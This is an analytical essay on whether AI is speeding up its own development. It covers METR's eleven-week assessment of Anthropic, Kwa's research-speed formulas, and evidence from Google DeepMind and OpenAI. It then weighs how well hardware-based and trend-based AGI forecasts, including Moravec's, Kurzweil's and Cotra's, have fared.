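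For language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both show faster progress since 2024. Image generation has no comparable series covering the period from the adversarial networks of 2014 to the systems of 2026, and the four-year ranking shows uneven progress with no lasting acceleration. There is very strong evidence that image models have improved greatly, but only weak evidence that their progress is accelerating. For video, there is hardly any evidence about the rate of progress.

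## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up AI research already, at least at Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. The evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI is less clear. Nobody knows whether the speed-up will keep growing. That depends on whether AI's contribution rises faster than new ideas get harder to find.

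### When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI can help researchers find better methods, which they can use to build better AI. A simple formula for the speed of this research is:

S = k · L^0.55 · C^0.45 / D

S is how quickly methods improve, in doublings of efficiency a year. L is research labour, including whatever AI adds to it, and C is the compute available for experiments. D is the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and k is a constant. The exponents are rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, which Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used in an analysis of Anthropic in mid-2026. With these exponents, doubling labour alone makes research 46 per cent faster, and doubling compute alone makes it 37 per cent faster. Dividing by D is a common assumption in growth economics, because people tend to find the easy improvements first.

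Suppose the number of chips stays fixed, the first doubling takes a year, and each doubling makes the next one 1.5 times as hard to find. Each doubling also multiplies research labour by making AI more useful to researchers. The table shows how long successive doublings would take.

| Each doubling multiplies labour by | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
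| 2 | 12 months | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 12 months | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The break-even point is about 2.1. Below it, each doubling takes longer than the last, although AI still helps. In the top row, the second doubling would take 18 months without AI. Above the break-even point, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five and a half years, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop them.

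In reality, the number of chips is growing, and Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times faster each year. Research in the top row would then speed up until it reached about 2.7 doublings a year, compared with 1.2 without AI. AI could therefore double the pace of progress for years without starting a runaway loop, and the pace would fall again once compute stopped growing.

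### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa worked out what this would mean for research. He treated a researcher's output, Y, as a combination of code and everything else, such as choosing questions and interpreting results:

Y = q^b · z^(1−b)

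Here q is the amount of code, z is the amount of other work, and b is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets b at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. A researcher who produces eight times as much code is then √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55), because experiments still need compute.

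This version assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa also tried weaker and stronger degrees of substitution, and the answer stayed close to 2.8 in both cases, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their day coding and use the hours they save for other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they would have to write it at least 23 times as fast, and their output would rise 2.75-fold. If code can easily replace other work, they will code almost all day, so they would need to write it only about four times as fast to produce eight times as much, and their output would rise about threefold.

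Kwa gives the increase in code for three quarters. The other columns apply his formulas to each one.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Output per researcher | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

This assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as before, which is doubtful. In an early 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 2.6). If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, and helps most with the least important code, Kwa's estimate of output per researcher falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

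People also write programs that they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, Kwa's colleagues have made a tool that maps a project's dependencies, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. A reader who commented on Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Someone who finishes extra jobs that weren't worth doing can become much faster without becoming much more useful, so a survey of AI users by METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable.

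Kwa's best guess, after allowing for these problems, is that AI coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the output of research, rather than an input such as the amount of code written. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of methods, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. It also interviewed about 15 staff. It didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

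Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Press reports quote several ranges around these figures, but the ranges measure different things.

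| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty about each model's score in the main analysis (95 per cent interval) |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results from other reasonable ways of doing the analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 | Speed-ups that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |

The first range is too narrow to rely on alone because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it does not account for the choice of which models to include. Much of the second range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

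The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated each from the day most employees could use it. Adding the newest models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of the speed-up from 1.7 times to 1.9. If progress had only jumped once in the spring, later models should have returned to the old rate of improvement.

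The philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless thinks that part of the rise was a single jump. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Ord estimates that without this gain, the index rose 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5, which is 1.9 times as fast. If 7.5 of those points came from the jump, the remaining 21 would be 1.4 times the old rate.

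Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR can reasonably base its own confidence on that evidence, but anyone who hasn't seen it has little reason to be more confident.

The comparison period is another weakness. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like a speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Rodriguez adds that Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting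 to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results people can grade clearly. Progress on open-ended work may have sped up less. But the index can also miss real gains. AI's progress on mathematics tests hasn't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous problems.

Despite these weaknesses, the report changed some well-informed people's minds. METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, since research usually gets harder and depends on compute. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. I think progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up, but the public evidence fits a speed-up of 1.4 times as well as it fits a doubling.

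### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate. With only the other 20 per cent of the increase, they would be improving at about 1.18 times the old rate. On this estimate, AI's help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

The same calculation for other estimates, keeping AI's share at 80 per cent, gives these results.

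| Overall speed-up | Rate without AI's help | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.08 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

Kwa's analysis gives a similar figure by a different method. If researchers are 2.5 times as productive, his formula implies that research is 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck. The exponents are rough, both estimates depend on Anthropic's data, and points on a benchmark index needn't rise in proportion to the speed of research.

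METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing, but its growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the change. The timing also suggests that AI was the cause, since the acceleration came at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

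METR thinks that factors besides AI played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025, and one researcher said that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff don't agree on AI's share, and the company redacted most of METR's reasoning about it. The estimate of 80 per cent for that share is therefore an informed guess. If the true share were 40 per cent, progress without AI would be running at 1.5 times the old rate, and AI would be adding only about 23 per cent to that.

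Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Kwa's formula, a twelvefold gain would make research about four times as fast, twice the speed-up that METR found from all causes together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

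Staff surveys have also misled Anthropic in the other direction. In its February risk report, the company used one to help argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

### Anthropic's threshold and its redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

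That defence is plausible, but the company still controls the evidence about itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can hold Anthropic to account when it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that a member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

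The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at about the level METR found. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive, not just twice, to double the speed of research.

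In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the overall acceleration.

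Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market launch. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company now considers the threshold met based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold on its own.

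Relying on forecasts makes sense for a warning system, because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one such acceleration only after it happened. But it hasn't published the forecasts, so the filing adds little independent evidence to METR's estimate. McCandlish had promised the company's own analysis within weeks, and Anthropic was still promising further reports when it made the filing.

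In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November, he announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If new internal models kept arriving every month or two, as they did in the summer and autumn, researchers would have to use an older model for that work a quarter to half of the time. This would slow AI's contribution to its own development but not stop it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original schedule or the 14-day wait.

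### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that, according to Google's published description, the model did not reach the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

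This is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without making its progress much faster. Kwa's model is consistent with this if the code is wordy or unimportant, or if other work limits the speed of progress. The same result is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because the two companies may use AI differently and have different indices.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded less cautious. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The feedback loop may have strengthened since October, or the index may have lagged behind the research. He may also have used "major" loosely, since AI can contribute a lot to a new model without changing the rate at which models improve. Because he gave no figure, his remark is weaker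 evidence than the October report.

OpenAI has published more about what its agents can do than about how fast its models are improving. TechRadar reported that the agents' success rates on shorter research tasks doubled between March and October. Those rates show how much work agents can do, but a company could hand over a great deal of routine work without its models improving any faster.

### Can AI come up with the ideas?

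If AI speeds up only coding, the work that people still do will eventually limit how much faster AI research can go. In the version of Kwa's model where code and other work are fairly poor substitutes for each other, researchers who write code 23 times as fast become 2.75 times as productive. Even instant coding would make them only four times as productive and research about 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic may already be near that limit. To speed up research much further, AI would have to help choose questions, design methods and judge results.

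AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The results fit Anthropic's statement in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

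There are signs that this is changing. Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. METR found that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of this ability in several areas. The tasks AI can do from start to finish aren't necessarily the ones that delay the rest of the research, so doing a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress.

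Epoch AI has proposed tracking this more precisely by dividing AI research into over sixty tasks in six categories and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The average rating could rise quickly without AI speeding up its own development much, if one essential task remained at 0.

Compute is the other likely bottleneck. AI can suggest and program a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each one needs chips, and so do the AI agents. If researchers and compute couldn't replace each other at all, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggested, extra AI labour would only leave more experiments waiting for chips. METR's finding is hard to reconcile with that estimate, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. AI may have helped researchers choose experiments better or get more out of each one.

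METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. Even if METR is right, the feedback loop won't necessarily make progress accelerate. In the growth model, progress can continue for years while each doubling takes longer than the one before.

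## How well have forecasts based on hardware and trends done?

Forecasts of computing hardware have been fairly accurate, but forecasts of when AI would reach a given level of ability have been much less so. A hardware trend shows how much compute people will be able to afford, but not how much they will need to reach that level. Since 2025, most forecasters who extrapolated AI's abilities directly have also been wrong, usually because they expected slower progress.

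### Matching the brain

The oldest method is to estimate how many calculations a brain does each second, then use Moore's law to work out when a computer that fast will be affordable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and knew how much computing a program had to do to match it.

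The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so at the same rate matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

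Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power had risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting it at 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s, when he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised the figure to 10^13. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

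The futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that this much computing power would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, he also bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person in conversation.

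In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009), who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, predicted that the fastest supercomputer would do about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. He thought that hardware would soon stop being the main obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. His average estimate was 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 2018 to 2036.

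| Hardware forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 a second for $10 million before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | About right |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 a second for $1,000 around 2023 | About 75 times too high |
| Legg, 2009: 10^18 a second in one supercomputer by 2020 | Reached in 2022 |

The second and third results use Kurzweil's own chart. He told Science Friday that its latest point was 135 billion calculations a second. That is what one dollar buys, so $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10^14. If price-performance keeps doubling about every 2.5 years, his forecast for 2023 will come true about 15 years late.

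Forecasts of AI are harder to score. The year Legg thought most likely has passed without agreement that anyone has built AGI, but most of his range is still open. He has since given a 50 per cent chance that "minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks most people can do, will exist by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Kurzweil has three years left on his bet. Hardware has not become as cheap as Kurzweil expected, so that would not be the reason if either forecast proved right.

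The brain comparison also leaves out learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so on Moravec's 1998 estimate a 30-year-old's brain has done roughly 10^23 operations. OpenAI used about that much compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far less capable than a 30-year-old in most respects.

Moravec also misjudged what people would pay. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when hiring a real person cost so much less, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 computers. Yet the same essay explains why companies now spend billions on AI. The owner of a large computer can train a program on it once, then copy the program to any number of smaller machines.

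### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a much more careful version of the brain comparison. She estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who discuss her model usually treat transformative AI as AGI.

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would need, using several "biological anchors". One was the calculation a brain does while a child grows up. Another was all the calculation done by our ancestors' nervous systems during evolution, which came to more than 10^40 FLOP. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which were based on training a neural network that did about as much calculation per second as a brain. The estimates from these anchors depended on how long the network had to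 act before it could learn whether it had done well. If that takes a second, training needs fairly little compute, but if it takes a year, each lesson uses a year's worth of calculation. Cotra gave each anchor a probability and combined their estimates.

The model then projected the supply of compute from the falling cost of calculation, rising budgets and better algorithms. A simplified version assumes that transformative AI requires 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a trillion times as much as GPT-3. Cotra's long-run assumptions were roughly that each year a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much calculation, developers would spend 1.4 times as much, and algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient. Effective compute would then grow about 2.4-fold a year and increase a trillionfold in 32 years, by 2052.

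The full model has the same median date, with a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The match is partly luck, because the full model used a wide range of targets and faster initial growth in spending.

### Can a brain tell us when someone will find the method?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the whole approach was unsound. He said the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they know almost nothing about the other two. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks it is no better to base a prediction on how much calculation the brain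 does, because computers and brains differ as much in how they use calculation as in how they use energy.

Cotra's defenders replied that the model estimates when one expensive method of building AGI will become affordable. If someone finds a cheaper method, AGI will come sooner, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the expensive method would work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

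In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended the focus on compute because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Paul Christiano wrote that, with modern software, someone could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have provided far more than 1,000 times as much computing for the same money, so by that measure hardware contributed more. But he added that no realistic amount of hardware would let the 1995 software play at the level of 2015, so by this second measure software matters more.

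This supports part of Yudkowsky's case. More compute helps only if somebody has a method that can use it, and a hardware chart can't show whether such a method exists. By 2020, however, the scaling laws had shown language models improving steadily with compute, which was evidence that one did. Later progress has counted against his doubts about scaling. Today's models still descend from GPT-3's design, although developers have added so much reinforcement learning that the models aren't a pure test of his prediction.

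### Which inputs were wrong?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because training runs became longer, a factor Cotra hadn't included. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, instead of the 1.3 times Cotra had assumed. Together, these increased effective compute 10.7-fold a year.

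Alexander writes that forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth, but 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone. Cotra's assumptions multiply to about 2.4-fold growth, so the error was larger than he says. The table shows the simplified model with the corrections applied, starting from 2020.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute a year | Years to a trillionfold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
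| Cotra's | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2052 |
| Algorithms corrected | 5.5-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander blames most of the forecast's failure on its estimate of algorithmic progress and says that correcting that estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. But in this simplified version, the two errors matter almost equally.

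Cotra acknowledged having little evidence about algorithmic progress. The main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implied that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test than on a broad ability that nobody has yet built. Using the 1.7-fold rate would have moved the forecast date only to 2045. Alexander thinks the larger problem was that AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target, and that compute savings are greater on harder ones.

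Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model rested on a few rough guesses, including the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra treated important growth rates as single numbers, which made the model overconfident. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined the answer, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable if the figure for algorithms had been different. Alexander replied that there was hardly any other research to choose from. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later found several other reasons to move the median to 2040, so the model left room for judgement.

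Even with corrected growth rates, the 2032 forecast is unreliable because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The date becomes 2034 if they improve 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, and 2028 if they improve tenfold, Epoch AI's more recent guess. The target of 10^35 is also a guess, though it matters less when growth is fast. A target 1,000 times higher would have added eight years under Cotra's assumptions but adds only three at 10.7-fold a year.

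In 2023, a more detailed model by Tom Davidson, which includes AI's help with research, gave a median date of 2043. John Crox's 2025 update moved it to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that the new date matches current opinion, but the match doesn't test the model, because the same recent progress shaped both.

### Extrapolating ability directly

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI can do instead of comparing computers with brains. In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about 5 hours. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too low and made a new guess of over 100 hours.

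Cotra had two reasons beyond that single measurement. First, the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Second, long projects consist largely of shorter ones, so agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might manage much bigger projects by dividing up the work. Cotra doubted this would work perfectly, since planning how to split a six-month project might take two months.

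Neither forecast can be scored properly. METR's highest estimate, 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is within the January range but longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably, so the true figure for the newest models could be far higher. Cotra also gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. It has not done so, with less than four weeks left in the year.

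In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider set of predictions in October, including his own and those of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
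| 80 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

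Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better overall but still underestimated it, by almost three decades in mathematics. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought extreme, has done unusually well. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. In the scenario, the leading company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026; Anthropic's actual rate then was about $65 billion.

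Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a test has roughly doubled its odds of success, and the same improvement would take a model at 10 per cent to about 20, not 12.

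These misses aren't independent, so they count for less than the same number of separate errors would. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks together, so anyone who underestimated it got several questions wrong. Forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* also separates gains in ability from their effects, accepting that people who predicted rapid gains were correct but asking where the predicted disruption is.

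Predictions of specific events have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

### One starting point, two doubling times

Small differences in the assumed growth rate soon lead to large differences in predicted ability. The table starts with a horizon of 5 hours, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and projects its growth at two rates.

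| Months later | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 1 |
| 6 | 9 hours | 14 hours | 1.6 |
| 12 | 16 hours | 40 hours | 2.4 |
| 18 | 30 hours | 113 hours | 3.8 |
| 24 | 54 hours | 320 hours | 5.9 |

One forecaster expects that in two years a model will be able to do a little over a week's work, and the other expects eight weeks' work. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Starting at the low end with slow doubling gives 29 hours after two years, while starting at the high end with fast doubling gives 666 hours.

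The forecasts differ less about when models will reach a given level. A horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is five doublings away, which takes 20 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by a factor of six about ability in a given year but by only 15 months about when models will reach 160 hours.

### When to trust a trend

A trend is most reliable when it has lasted through many doublings, its causes are still present, and the forecast covers a much shorter period than the record. Transistor counts met these conditions for decades. Moravec describes how engineers warned in the mid-1970s, and again in 1996, that chips were about to stop improving. Each time, laboratories already had solutions that the industry hadn't yet needed.

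But a trend can continue while the benefit people expected from it disappears. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, although transistors kept shrinking. Extrapolating clock speeds alone would have given little warning of this, but someone who knew that the gains depended on falling voltages could have anticipated it.

Trends in AI scores often slow because models approach the maximum score. FrontierMath can't record much more progress above 94 per cent, however fast models improve. New methods can also make scores rise faster than the trend, as reasoning models did in 2024. Forecasters then have to decide whether a few unusual results are a fluke or a new trend. Todd usually forecast something between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

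A trend can also change its own causes. Around 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same pace after AI matched people, since AIs thinking thousands of times faster could presumably design chips faster too. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' research was what would keep the trend going. He could be right if chips get harder to improve at the same rate as AI gets better at improving them, but nothing guarantees that.

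Training compute has been growing for a long time, but its growth depends mostly on spending, which can't keep rising at its recent rate. A forecast that extends the trend into the 2030s therefore also predicts how much investors will spend.
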